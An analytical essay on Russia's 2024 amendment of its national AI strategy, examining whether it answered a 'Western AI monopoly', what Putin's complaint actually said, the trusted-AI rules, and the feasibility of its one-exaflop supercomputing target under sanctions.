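# Russia's February 2024 AI strategy update and the claim of a Western AI monopoly

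## How the 2019 strategy came to be amended in February 2024

On 15 February 2024, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 124, which amended the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030. He had approved the original strategy in October 2019 by Decree No. 490. The state news agency TASS reported the day after the signing that the changes ran to about 40 pages. They left the end date of 2030 in place.

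Outside Russia, the decree is known mostly through a speech Putin gave on 24 November 2023 at AI Journey, the annual AI conference that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, organises in Moscow. He called foreign dominance of AI in Russia unacceptable and announced a new edition of the strategy. Press reports linked the two statements. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), a reprint of a Reuters story, continues "so Russia must up its game". GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* also tied the coming strategy to a wish to rival the West. As a result, Decree No. 124 is commonly described as Russia's answer to a Western AI monopoly. The "so" in the Express Tribune headline implies a cause, and at least part of that claim can be checked against the dates.

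### What a presidential strategy binds the government to do

A strategy of this kind is a planning document that mainly binds the state itself. Decree No. 490, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), required the government to add AI to the national programme for the digital economy by 15 December 2019, including a federal project devoted to AI, to report to the president on progress every year, and to provide money for the strategy whenever it drafts a federal budget between 2020 and 2030. The strategy also serves as the basis for national and regional state programmes and for the plans of state corporations and companies in which the state holds shares.

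Private firms feel the effects more indirectly, for instance through subsidy conditions or later legislation. In *Контуры развития информационного законодательства в контексте документов стратегического развития Российской Федерации*, the legal scholar Дейнеко (2024) counts both strategic documents and technology itself among the influences on Russian information law.

The 2019 strategy has three aims: to raise the population's welfare and quality of life, to secure national security and public order, and to make the economy durably competitive, with a leading position in AI worldwide. It describes Russia as well placed for this, citing the country's mathematical education and the strength of domestic search engines and social networks in the home market. One of its seven binding principles is technological sovereignty, meaning the necessary degree of Russian self-reliance in AI. The strategy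 also says that a few leading players in the global AI market were working to secure their dominance and putting up barriers to everyone else. It names no country in that passage, but the November 2023 speech made recognisably the same complaint four years later.

### From the order to the signature

The instruction to amend the strategy came out of an earlier AI Journey conference, held on 23 and 24 November 2022. Kremlin conferences and meetings often lead to a list of instructions that assigns tasks and deadlines to named officials. Putin approved the list for this conference, numbered Pr-172, on 29 January 2023. Item 5 of the list, *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023), required the Presidential Administration and the government to draft, by 1 June 2023, a decree amending the 2019 strategy, and to involve the AI Alliance, an industry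 association. Anton Vaino, the head of the administration, and Mikhail Mishustin, the prime minister, were responsible for the task.

Item 5 also required the amendments to include measures for introducing AI throughout the economy, the social sphere and public administration. The rest of the list also promotes AI adoption. Companies that take federal subsidies would have to use modern technologies, including AI, and every national project would have to provide for AI. An "index of intellectual maturity" would measure how far industries and public bodies had adopted it, and a ranking would grade universities' AI training mainly by what graduates earned in their first year. Several items favour domestic products, such as Russian cloud platforms and industrial robots. None of the items on the list mentions Western dominance, foreign AI models or generative AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT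 two months earlier.

The order to revise the strategy came almost ten months before the speech, so the speech cannot have prompted the revision. The order's stated purpose was domestic adoption of AI. The speech could still have influenced the result, because the drafters missed their deadline by more than eight months and finished after it was given.

On 19 July 2023 Putin held a government meeting on AI. According to Interfax's *Putin orders increasing number of companies with state capital using AI* (2023), he asked for budget support for AI research centres and wanted more companies with state capital to use AI. The instructions from that meeting appeared on 7 September and introduced generative AI into the official documents. Interfax's *Putin orders faster implementation of AI in state corporations, public entities* (2023) lists among the tasks research on large language models and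 generative AI, with annual federal funding, and help for Russian makers of supercomputer parts. Eleven weeks before Putin's remarks on monopoly, an AFP report carried by The Moscow Times, *Putin Orders State Support for AI as Race Heats Up* (2023), placed the instructions in the context of growing competition with the West and the success of ChatGPT.

In the November speech Putin promised the new edition "shortly" and attributed the extensive amendments to the technology's rapid growth. He wanted it first to provide for more fundamental and applied research on generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. Officials were already planning around the document by 14 December, when Nikita Yakunov of the economy ministry told a working group that the job for 2024 was to design a federal project to fit the strategy, according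 to АНО «Цифровая экономика» (2023), which hosted the meeting. Another list of instructions followed in January 2024. TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy* reported that the government was to provide for large generative models in key sectors and report by 1 July. Putin signed Decree No. 124 four weeks later, 83 days after the speech.

### What held the draft up

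No official seems to have explained the delay publicly. The best evidence of its cause is a remark Mishustin made in September 2023, three months after the draft was due, reported in Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. He said the government still needed to prepare an updated strategy, and that the important thing "right now" was to settle the basic scenarios for supporting AI on which it would rest. This suggests that the work was at an early stage, rather than that a finished text was waiting for a political occasion.

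Other tasks on the January list were also delayed. The government had until 15 April 2023 to make modern technology a condition of federal subsidies, but the September instructions required it to speed up the work and set a new deadline of 15 October. A general backlog would therefore explain at least part of the delay without a change of political purpose.

Generative AI probably accounts for some of the remaining delay. The amended strategy includes observations that would not have appeared in 2019: some models presented in 2022 had more than a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and search companies were announcing the integration of large models within weeks of the related research papers. These details come from a summary of Russian AI law as of 20 April 2024, *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской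 Федерации* (2024). They fit Putin's explanation that the technology had moved quickly, but they don't prove that rewriting the strategy for generative AI caused the delay.

There is much less evidence that anger at a Western monopoly delayed or redirected the draft. When Putin voiced that anger in November 2023, he was already promising the document soon. Drafters could still have changed the wording in the remaining twelve weeks, and outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the intermediate drafts. The state's own records suggest that the update dates back to January 2023. *Operational headquarters*, a page on what appears to be a test copy of the government's National portal in the field of AI, lists the updated strategy as a completed result alongside the maturity index and the university ranking, both of which were tasks from Pr-172.

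### What Decree No. 124 changed

Some of the changes are to definitions. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a note from a regulatory information service, lists "dataset", "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new ones. But the 2019 strategy already defined a dataset and described strong AI as a system able to solve varied tasks, think and adapt as a human does. The main addition is the definition of large generative models, which reflects developments in the field since 2019.

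The list of challenges changed more pointedly. A passage quoted by TASS attributes new difficulties to economic change and to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" in 2022 and 2023. "Unfriendly countries" is Russia's official term for states that have imposed sanctions on it. The difficulties include too little computing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI products, and shortages of skilled people and innovative research. Another passage attributes restrictions on access to AI technologies to unfair competition by the same countries.

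These passages are the strongest support in the text for reading the decree as a reply to the West. But the grievance in them is that Western states were withholding technology Russia wanted, while the complaint about a monopoly is that foreign systems are too widespread. The 2019 sentence on market dominance, which comes closest to the monopoly argument, appears almost word for word in the April 2024 summary. If the monopoly had been the main reason for the rewriting, the drafters would probably have sharpened that sentence first.

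The amendment also left the three aims unchanged. It expanded the principles from seven to eleven by dropping "reasonable thrift" and adding five: effective use of AI, openness and accessibility, continuity, security, and reliability of source data. Technological sovereignty remained a principle.

Access to infrastructure now heads the list of tasks, replacing support for research, which came first in 2019. Another task is to stimulate the introduction of AI "in sectors of the economy and the social sphere", a phrase that also appears in item 5 of the January 2023 list. A third makes trusted AI technologies, meaning those that meet state requirements for security and reliability, compulsory wherever a failure could harm Russia's security. The amended strategy also sets out plans for a certification system, voluntary for most organisations and compulsory for operators of critical information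 infrastructure. It rules out delegating moral decisions that affect a person's life or health to an AI system, and legal responsibility for what a system does always rests with a person or a company.

Finally, the amendments added numerical targets. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the original goals as qualitative. The amended strategy has ten headline indicators, from supercomputing capacity to public trust in AI, with values for 2022 and targets for 2030. At least one figure, the target of 11.2 trillion roubles in extra output, may predate the speech. An undated report, *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction*, attributes a forecast of more than 11 trillion roubles by 2030 to the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko,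 and presents it alongside market figures that Mishustin gave in September 2023.

Decree No. 124 also requires federal ministries to write AI strategies for their sectors, and state corporations to write their own and send them to the economy ministry. The federal AI project moves into a wider national project on the "data economy". Werner (2024), in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, gives 1 July 2024 as the deadline for bringing AI development into it.

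### The strategy in late 2026

The amended strategy is still the governing document, but Putin has since added to the institutions around it. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reported for Reuters that at AI Journey in November 2025 Putin called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models, which he described as vital to sovereignty. A presidential commission on AI followed in February 2026. The newswire GMT8 Press, in *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026), reports that Putin announced a committee for AI strategy at a Kremlin meeting on 10 April, but it may have mistaken the existing commission for a new one.

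A national plan for introducing AI is also under way. Work on it began before the April 2026 meeting from which it is usually dated. At that meeting, Putin set 2030 as the target for AI across all sectors, according to a copy of an RT report, *Putin orders major AI project* (2026). Mishustin had already said on 8 December 2025 that the government was drawing up a plan for generative AI in public administration, the regions and the economy, according to TASS's *Russian government drafting plan to introduce AI across key sectors*. On 6 February 2026, Andrey Vorobyov, who chairs the State Council's commission on the data economy, described the plan as a task from the president, according to Институт развития информационного общества's *IIS representative participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026).

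On 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey, Putin proposed updating the strategy further and approving a national action plan. He said this was needed because leadership in AI now depends on how well people and autonomous systems work together, which means reorganising management, production and social services. In the same speech he called for sovereign models, meaning models trained and controlled within Russia, and for protecting infrastructure from dependence on outsiders, according to Герцен (2026), *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ*.

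The strategy that Putin amended in 2024 runs to 2030, but reports from 2026 give other dates. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes Putin as calling the strategy "рассчитанную до 2036 года" (designed to run to 2036). The parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета also gives 2036 in *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026). The business daily Ведомости, in *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026), gives 2036 in the headline but 2026 in the summary, which is presumably a misprint.

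Taken literally, the quoted words misdescribe that document. Putin may have misspoken, or he may have meant that the next edition should run to 2036. His decree of May 2024, *О национальных целях развития Российской Федерации на период до 2030 года* (2024), already sets national goals to 2030 with an outlook to 2036. The end date will be certain only when a new decree fixes it.

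## What Putin meant by a Western AI monopoly

The monopoly story rests on one sentence from the speech Putin gave at AI Journey on 24 November 2023. The Kremlin published a transcript, and Dubow (2023) linked to it in a commentary for The Moscow Times, but most readers abroad read the sentence in a news agency's translation. In the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin plans AI boost in Russia* (2023), it reads: "Monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable, dangerous, and inadmissible." The English report from the Russian state agency TASS, *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin*, differs only in ending with "impermissible". AFP's translation, which The Moscow Times carried, has "foreign creations" instead of "foreign technology" but also includes "in Russia".

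The Reuters report, as reprinted by The Express Tribune, quotes Putin calling "the monopoly and domination of such systems, such alien systems" unacceptable and dangerous, but omits the location. The longer wording, which includes it, is almost certainly right. The AP and TASS versions are so close that one may have borrowed from the other, but AFP clearly made its own translation. A separate summary by the independent Russian outlet Meduza, *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), also reports that Putin objected to the dominance of Western products in Russia.

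The word "such" narrows the sentence further. In AFP's account, it follows a complaint that Western search engines and generative models ignore Russian culture. So Putin was rejecting the dominance of the Russian market by foreign systems he considered biased, which is a much weaker claim than saying the West must not lead the world in AI.

### From the Russian market to the world

The claim became stronger in headlines and opening lines. AP quoted Putin's sentence in full but opened with the need "to prevent a Western monopoly". The Independent ran the story as Associated Press' *Putin to boost AI work in Russia to fight a Western monopoly* (2023), and the rest of the headline describes the Western monopoly itself as "unacceptable and dangerous". AFP opened with Putin saying that the West already had a "dangerous" monopoly, while Reuters opened with a warning that the West should not be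 allowed to develop one. These openings differ on whether the monopoly existed, and Putin's sentence doesn't settle it, because he said only that foreign dominance in Russia was unacceptable.

Reuters' early, shorter story, *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI*, shows how the words "in Russia" dropped out. It paraphrases the key sentence instead of quoting it, and refers to Western platforms gaining "a monopoly in AI technology". The fuller Reuters story kept that framing and added the quotation without "in Russia". GZERO Media then printed the AP and Reuters wordings side by side, as though Putin had made two separate remarks, and interpreted the Reuters one as being about AI under foreign powers in general.

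Hostile or careless Western editing can't fully explain the broader reading of Putin's words, since TASS put "West's monopoly on AI" in its headline. Putin had also encouraged that reading. He used to say that whoever held a monopoly in AI would be "ruler of the world", as the business outlet RBC recalled in *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). Anyone who remembered that line would easily connect it to the 2023 speech. RBC mentioned it because Putin had just revised it, saying in November 2026 that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority.

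### Market power and cultural bias

Before the speech, the 2019 strategy (Decree No. 490) had already objected, in paragraph 16, to the dominance of a few leading firms and the barriers they put up. The Russian word it used was доминирование (dominance), not monopoly. The preceding paragraph described a home market where Russian search services and social networks held leading positions.

In 2019 the worry was about the world market, and Russia's own market looked fairly safe. In 2023 Putin was worried about the Russian market. The press dropped "in Russia" from his speech, which made the speech sound more like the 2019 strategy than it was.

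In CSET's translation, the strategy's principle of support for competition rules out restricting competition "between Russian organizations" but gives foreign suppliers no such protection. Another principle favours domestic technology. The drafters seem to have minded mainly that the dominant sellers were not Russian, since an objection to monopoly as such would be a reason to want more sellers of any nationality.

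Putin's complaint about cultural bias is a separate one that does not appear in the 2019 survey of the world market. The closest passage there is a technical remark in paragraph 8 that a machine-learning system needs representative, relevant and correctly labelled data to find an unbiased solution. Four years later, Putin applied that idea to culture. He said that when a developer sets a machine a creative task, the machine solves it using only English-language data, so an algorithm may indicate that Russian science, music and literature "simply do not exist". He called this cancellation and said that AI built to Western standards could be xenophobic.

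Putin's complaints about monopoly and about Western values need different remedies. If five rival American companies shared the Russian market equally, none would have a monopoly, but his objection to Western values would remain. If one American company held the whole market with a model trained extensively on Russian literature, the charge that it ignored Russian culture would mostly disappear, but the company could still raise prices or leave. Replacing Western models with a Chinese one would end Western dominance, but Russians would still be using a foreign model.

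### The argument step by step

Putin ran the two complaints together, and the argument that results has roughly this shape:

1. Foreign models dominate the Russian market, or soon will.
2. These models carry Western values and leave out Russian culture.
3. It is dangerous to depend on them.
4. Russia therefore needs models of its own.

Western developers were ahead in 2023. GZERO Media cited a count of significant machine-learning systems, used by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in which the United States had 16, Britain eight, China three and Russia one. Reuters placed China alongside the United States as a leader, which is hard to reconcile with a purely Western monopoly. It put Russia in a second tier with India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several European countries.

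But these comparisons show who builds AI, not what people in Russia use. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia at the time, and Sberbank had launched its own chatbot, GigaChat, in test mode that April. In the same speech, Putin praised Sberbank and the technology company Yandex for developing their own language models. Putin's remark about dominance in Russia is therefore better read as a forecast than as a description. The forecast was reasonable enough, because Russians would look for ways to reach foreign chatbots if they found them much better.

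Putin has also put the point more mildly. At a meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a foreign-policy forum, he said that platforms using AI were mostly of foreign origin and that Russia had to develop its own sovereign AI, according to HSE University in Moscow, which runs an AI information portal. This claim is easier to defend than one of monopoly, though it still concerns the platforms' origin rather than their use.

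Open-weight models complicate the forecast. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If the developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines and retrain it on their own data. The developer can no longer cut those users off, so it loses much of its market power over them. The 2019 strategy makes a related point in paragraph 11, where it lists the ready availability of AI tools, including open-source programs, among the reasons AI was spreading so fast. It doesn't reconcile this with the barriers it criticizes five paragraphs later.

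A model downloaded as published weights still has whatever leanings its developer trained into it, and users who want the next version depend on the developer to publish that too. Published weights also make it harder to say what counts as a Russian model. A company in Moscow could train one from scratch or adapt foreign weights with Russian text. The adapted model might represent Russian culture well and run outside any foreign company's control, but Russia would still depend on others for the research and computing that produced the original.

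### Do Western models carry Western values?

Taken literally, the remark about "only English-language data" is wrong. ChatGPT could converse in Russian in 2023, which it could not have learned from English text alone. A weaker version is plausible, since a model trained mostly on English text will probably know more about what English speakers write about. But the accounts by AP, AFP, Reuters and Meduza include no specific bad answer from a specific model. Putin gave the vanished Russian literature only as an example of what an algorithm could produce.

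His claim about values is more careful. According to AP, he objected that many systems are made for the Western market and reflect Western ethics, social norms and policies that Russia rejects. The idea that models reflect somebody's norms is hard to dispute, because developers decide which requests a chatbot should refuse and which answers it should prefer, and there is no neutral way to decide.

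This applies just as much to Russian models, since Putin wasn't asking for neutral ones. According to TASS, he wanted traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples to be the foundation of domestic research, and he asked libraries and archives to supply training data promptly and free of charge. He also said that domestic models should reflect the diversity of world culture. A model might reflect both traditional values and that diversity when the subject is Tolstoy, but it is much harder to see how it would on subjects where the Russian state's idea of traditional values conflicts with other people's.

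### Why dependence might be dangerous

Putin gave his most concrete account of the danger three years later, at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026), he said Russia must not end up in a position where outsiders "press a button and everything stops working". He considered it no less dangerous that outsiders might covertly use a program in their own interests. As a precedent, he cited foreign partners who had "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position.

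The fear that foreign suppliers could leave is the best-supported step in Putin's argument, because something similar had already happened. Sanctions over the war in Ukraine had blocked access to computer parts, as AFP noted in 2023. Both of Putin's fears concern dependence on foreign companies, which can influence Russian users while they stay and harm them by leaving. "Monopoly" describes only part of this dependence, since a supplier that leaves the market is hardly dominating it.

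Even so, it doesn't follow that Russia needs its own models. A country afraid of being cut off could buy from several suppliers in different countries or keep copies of open-weight models, and one afraid of being ignored could make more of its literature available to everyone who trains a model. Russia needs domestic models only if it also wants to decide for itself how they behave, so the conclusion depends mostly on the premise about values.

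It is also uncertain whether Russia can build them. Carnegie Endowment (2020) judged that Russia had no chance of catching up with the United States and China in AI, even if it made AI its highest priority, but could become a serious player and a local leader in some areas. Local leadership might be enough for the argument Putin made in 2023, which was about the Russian market, but it would not break a world monopoly.

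Dubow accepted that Putin's plans addressed real problems but thought they came about ten years late. He argued that Russia might well have become a leader in AI if it had carried them out earlier and kept its troops at home. On this view, Putin's policies held Russian AI back more than Western companies did.

### Protection or censorship

The main objection to the argument is that a government that can keep foreign values out of chatbots can also keep out criticism of itself. AP placed the speech in the context of Putin's long crackdown on the opposition and civil society groups, which it said had accompanied his promotion of "traditional values" and grown harsher since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Given that crackdown, a rule that models must respect traditional values would probably be applied to criticism of the government as well as to literature.

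GZERO Media reported in 2023 that Yandex, then under a Dutch holding company, was selling its Russian assets after clashes with Moscow's censors. It added that the state distrusted Yandex and had largely left it out of AI planning in favour of state-owned firms such as Sberbank. That last point may be too strong, since Putin praised Yandex's models in the speech and cited its work with institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences on a national collection of Russian-language texts as an example to follow.

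Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* (2025) reported that at the AI Journey conference in late 2025, Putin saw assistants based on Sberbank's GigaChat, as well as Yandex's generative model, Alice AI. He had toured a similar exhibition in 2024, when Sberbank's staff showed him what GigaChat could do, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Russia therefore has products to offer in place of foreign ones, but these tours don't show how many Russians prefer them.

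The government's case still deserves a hearing. Putin argues that cultural heritage preserves national identity and therefore the diversity of the world. A democracy could also dislike the idea of a few foreign companies choosing how a chatbot explains its history to schoolchildren. In November 2026 Putin warned that a model trained on someone else's values "imperceptibly suggests" those values to millions of people and shapes their minds. But if that is true, whoever controls a Russian model has the same power over Russians, and in the same speech he said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of sovereign models. This would be less worrying if courts and newspapers could challenge the state's choices. Putin proposes Russian control without saying who would check it.

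### What became of the argument by 2026

Over those three years culture became more prominent in Putin's argument. He told the 2026 conference that training models on Russian values was a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking" as well as technological independence, according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). He also wanted Russia to prove the advantage of its values as well as preserve its identity. In 2023 he had mostly complained that Western systems left Russia out, but now he described a contest in which Russia also hoped to persuade people. He made much the same practical request as before, asking scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training.

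Putin also addressed market power. Ведомости reported that he proposed a window on smartphones in which users would choose an AI application. Competition regulators have used such windows for browsers and search engines, because most people keep whatever comes installed on the phone. This is the only proposal here that treats foreign dominance as an ordinary market problem, and it could help Russian chatbots without banning any foreign ones. Whether it would widen people's choice depends on which applications the window must include.

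Selling Russian models abroad would test how far Putin's principle extends. The 2019 strategy already aimed for a significant share of the global market and promised support for exports. Putin came close to making a sales pitch in his 2023 speech when, in Meduza's summary, he warned that other cultures could suffer the same digital cancellation as Russia's and called for a multipolar technological world. A government that agrees with him has the same reason to be wary of Russian models as it does to avoid American ones. A chatbot that Sberbank ran from Moscow would be sovereign only in Russia. To offer a foreign buyer real sovereignty, a Russian company would have to hand over the weights and let the buyer retrain the model on the buyer's own values.

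## Technological sovereignty and the supercomputing target under sanctions

Hardware is the hardest test of Russia's technological sovereignty. A country that has a model's weights still needs computers to train and run it, and Russia's fastest computers use American chips.

Paragraph 19 of the 2019 strategy defines technological sovereignty as ensuring the "necessary level" of Russian self-reliance in AI, including through the predominant use of domestic technology. Both "necessary" and "predominant" leave room for imports. Self-reliance is a weaker aim than self-sufficiency, which would mean making everything at home, including chips, because a self-reliant country can buy abroad as long as it could manage if foreign suppliers stopped selling. The rest of the 2019 text fits the weaker aim, since it provides for recruiting foreign specialists, joining international open-source projects and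 helping chip designers buy the intellectual property they need. But the strategy sets no threshold for the necessary level, so officials can defend or object to almost any amount of dependence.

Decree No. 124 required trusted AI, set numerical targets, and attributed some of Russia's difficulties to sanctions. Those sanctions had changed what technological sovereignty meant in practice. In 2019, Russian companies that chose domestic hardware were often passing over better foreign goods, but by 2024 they could no longer buy many of those goods. *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Russia's first federal AI law, in force since 1 September 2026, makes sovereign AI a national goal.

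### Trusted AI technologies

*Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Ensuring National Security* (Zharova, 2025) quotes the decree's full definition of trusted AI technologies. The technologies must meet security standards and exclude any possibility of harming people, violating their basic rights or damaging the interests of society and the state. Their developers must have followed principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics.

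No AI system meets the requirement if it is taken literally, because nobody can rule out every possible harm. Its practical meaning depends on the standards and on who applies them. Russia had published 61 AI standards by February 2025, but Zharova found that laws and standards defined only objectivity and non-discrimination, not ethics.

The definition doesn't mention country of origin, so a foreign open-weight model could in principle pass and a Russian one could fail. How often that would happen depends on the scoring. *От угроз к доверию* (Чечулин, 2025), a set of slides by the head of a digital forensics centre in St Petersburg, proposed a state register that would give datasets, models and software between 0 and 2 points each. A system's score would be the weighted average of the scores of its weakest dataset, weakest model and weakest piece of software, multiplied by three. Only systems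 with the maximum score of 6 could be used without restriction in critical conditions. Models would lose points for closed code, which would lower the score of ChatGPT and of any Russian model whose owner kept its code secret.

The averaging looks too lenient. If the three parts had equal weight, a system with perfect data and software but a model that scored zero would still get 4, enough for non-critical everyday applications. The register was also slow to arrive. A 2025 work plan scheduled the design of such a register for December of that year, 22 months after the decree made trusted AI compulsory.

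### The targets for 2030

The April 2024 summary of Russian AI law lists all ten headline indicators. The last column of this table shows the calculated increase each target requires.

| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 target | Rise required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined capacity of AI supercomputers | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop | 13.7-fold |
| GDP gain from AI | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles, cumulative | not comparable |
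| AI development services | 12 billion roubles a year | 60 billion roubles a year | 5-fold |
| Organisations' spending on AI | 123 billion roubles a year | 850 billion roubles a year | 6.9-fold |
| University graduates trained in AI | 3,048 a year | 15,500 a year | 5.1-fold |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | 80% | 16-fold |
| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| Priority sectors highly ready for AI | 12% | 95% | 83 points |
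| Papers at top-ranked (A*) AI conferences | 113 a year | 450 a year | 4-fold |
| Papers in top-quartile journals | 103 a year | 450 a year | 4.4-fold |

In the GDP row, the first figure covers a single year and the second is the total gain over all the years to 2030, so the two don't show a 56-fold rise. If the count starts in 2023, the target averages 1.4 trillion roubles a year.

The decree's ten indicators measure the growth of AI in Russia, but none measures how much of the technology is Russian, even though technological sovereignty is the decree's central principle. An exaflop of smuggled Nvidia chips would meet the computing target just as fully as an exaflop of Russian chips, though the Russian chips would do far more for sovereignty.

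### Which exaflop?

An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second, but a computer's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Neural networks can work with 16 bits or fewer, and chips process these shorter numbers much faster. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) lists the American supercomputer Frontier at 1.102 exaflops on Linpack, the 64-bit test, and 7.94 exaflops on a test that mixes precisions.

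The indicator refers only to "maximum capacity", with no precision attached. The baseline offers a way to check. Абрамов and Абрамов (2023), in *Ноябрь 2022*, a study of the world's supercomputers, list the Linpack scores of the seven Russian machines in the November 2022 TOP500. Yandex owned three of them (Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov), Sberbank two, and the telecoms company MTS and Moscow State University one each. In petaflops, or thousandths of an exaflop, they add up as follows:

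21.53 + 16 + 12.8 + 11.95 + 6.6 + 2.48 + 2.26 = 73.62

The Linpack scores add up to 0.0736 exaflop, which gives the strategy's figure of 0.073 if truncated rather than rounded to 0.074. The drafters almost certainly used this sum, which means the target is one exaflop of 64-bit arithmetic.

The number of chips also indicates that Yandex alone had passed the target before Putin signed the decree, if the target meant 16-bit arithmetic. According to Linux Adictos' *The 59th edition of the top 500 has already been published*, the three Yandex machines contained 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) for 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the machines a combined peak of about 1.18 exaflops.

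Reaching a 64-bit exaflop from the 2022 baseline would take growth of about 39 percent a year for eight years. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs at 56 to 66 teraflops, according to IntelliNews. At 60 teraflops each, about 17,000 H100s would supply the whole exaflop. At 16-bit precision, where an H100 reaches nearly 1,000 teraflops, about 1,000 would be enough.

The figure of 17,000 is on the low side because it assumes peak speed. China's LineShine, the current leader of the TOP500, reached about 80 percent of its peak on Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). At that rate, Russia would need about 21,000 H100s. In *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Shilov puts a machine with 15,000 H100s at 450 petaflops (the article prints "teraflops" but must mean petaflops), or 30 teraflops per chip. At that speed, the target would require more than 30,000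 chips.

Russian institutions already quote computing speeds at low precision, which gives higher numbers. In April 2025, www1.ru (2025) credited Moscow State University's MSU-270 with 400 petaflops "for AI work". Figures quoted for AI normally use low precision, so this almost certainly doesn't amount to two-fifths of the national target of one exaflop. If the government announces that Russia has reached an exaflop, it will be important to check the precision used.

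### One exaflop in 2026

The strategy's 2030 target for the whole of Russia is less than what one American machine, Frontier, achieved in June 2022, when it passed one exaflop. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflops and kept first place in the November 2026 list, according to TOP500 (2026).

The largest AI data centres are bigger still. According to estimates in slides published on a Moscow State University website in July 2026, a one-gigawatt centre such as xAI's Colossus 2 holds about a million AI chips and could perform some 30 exaflops of 64-bit arithmetic. On that estimate, one company's site would have 30 times the capacity Russia is aiming for.

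China's official total for AI computing was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, according to the technology site ServerNews (2026). That figure probably counts low-precision arithmetic, so it isn't directly comparable with Russia's. If it is a 16-bit figure, the 17,000 H100s that would meet Russia's target provide about 17 exaflops on the same scale, and China's total is roughly 130 times as large.

The official indicator's use of 64-bit arithmetic is also becoming less suitable for AI. According to the same Moscow slides, Nvidia's B300 and several rival AI chips have almost no 64-bit capability. A Russian company that managed to obtain thousands of B300s would greatly increase its ability to train models but barely raise the indicator.

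### Where the chips would come from

All seven Russian machines on the 2022 list used Nvidia accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Even Lomonosov-2, which the Russian firm T-Platforms built for Moscow State University, combined them with Intel processors. All seven also connected their chips with InfiniBand, a networking technology whose leading maker, Mellanox, now belongs to Nvidia. Абрамов and Абрамов argue that the most powerful Russian supercomputers would need a specially designed network that can't be bought, so Russia would have to develop its own. Russian institutes have developed networks before, but only one of their designs was ever used in a TOP500 machine.

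In September 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, including the H100, to Russia and China. Russia could keep using the machines it already had, but replacing or expanding them became much harder.

Some restricted chips still get through. In July 2025 the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international centre in Dubna, near Moscow, upgraded its Govorun supercomputer with two nodes containing H100s. JINR's *Performance of Govorun Supercomputer for AI tasks increased by more than third* (2025) puts the machine's new peak at 2.2 petaflops, about 0.2 percent of the national target. Grey imports, meaning purchases through intermediaries in third countries without the manufacturer's approval, can plausibly supply a laboratory, but it would be much harder to obtain 17,000 chips that way and then get spare parts and technical support for years.

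The largest Russian plan nevertheless called for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. The Digital Economy organisation, which had hosted the working group on the strategy, proposed it in late 2023. Maxim Koposov, who runs the technology firm Promobit, estimated the cost at $6 billion. According to IntelliNews, he also doubted that anyone could import so many chips without the manufacturer noticing, and thought the money would be better spent developing Russian accelerators.

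At 60 teraflops a chip, the ten machines would have had a peak of six to nine exaflops. A few months later, Putin signed a target of one exaflop. The drafters may have judged the proposal unrealistic or never seriously considered it. A determined buyer with access to the market could reach one exaflop, but Russia's difficulty is getting that access.

### The processors promised for 2024

The 2019 strategy promised domestic chips, which would remove that difficulty. By 2024, Russian developers were to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as the world's best. By 2030, these were to be widely available in Russia and abroad, and specialised data centres were to run on them.

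No official seems to have announced that Russia had met or dropped the 2024 goal. The evidence suggests that Russia missed it by a long way. The new nodes in Dubna used Nvidia chips a year after the deadline, and none of the ten indicators added in 2024 is for a processor. Manufacturing was also an obstacle. Russian firms such as Baikal Electronics relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce their advanced designs, but TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia's own factories use much older technology.

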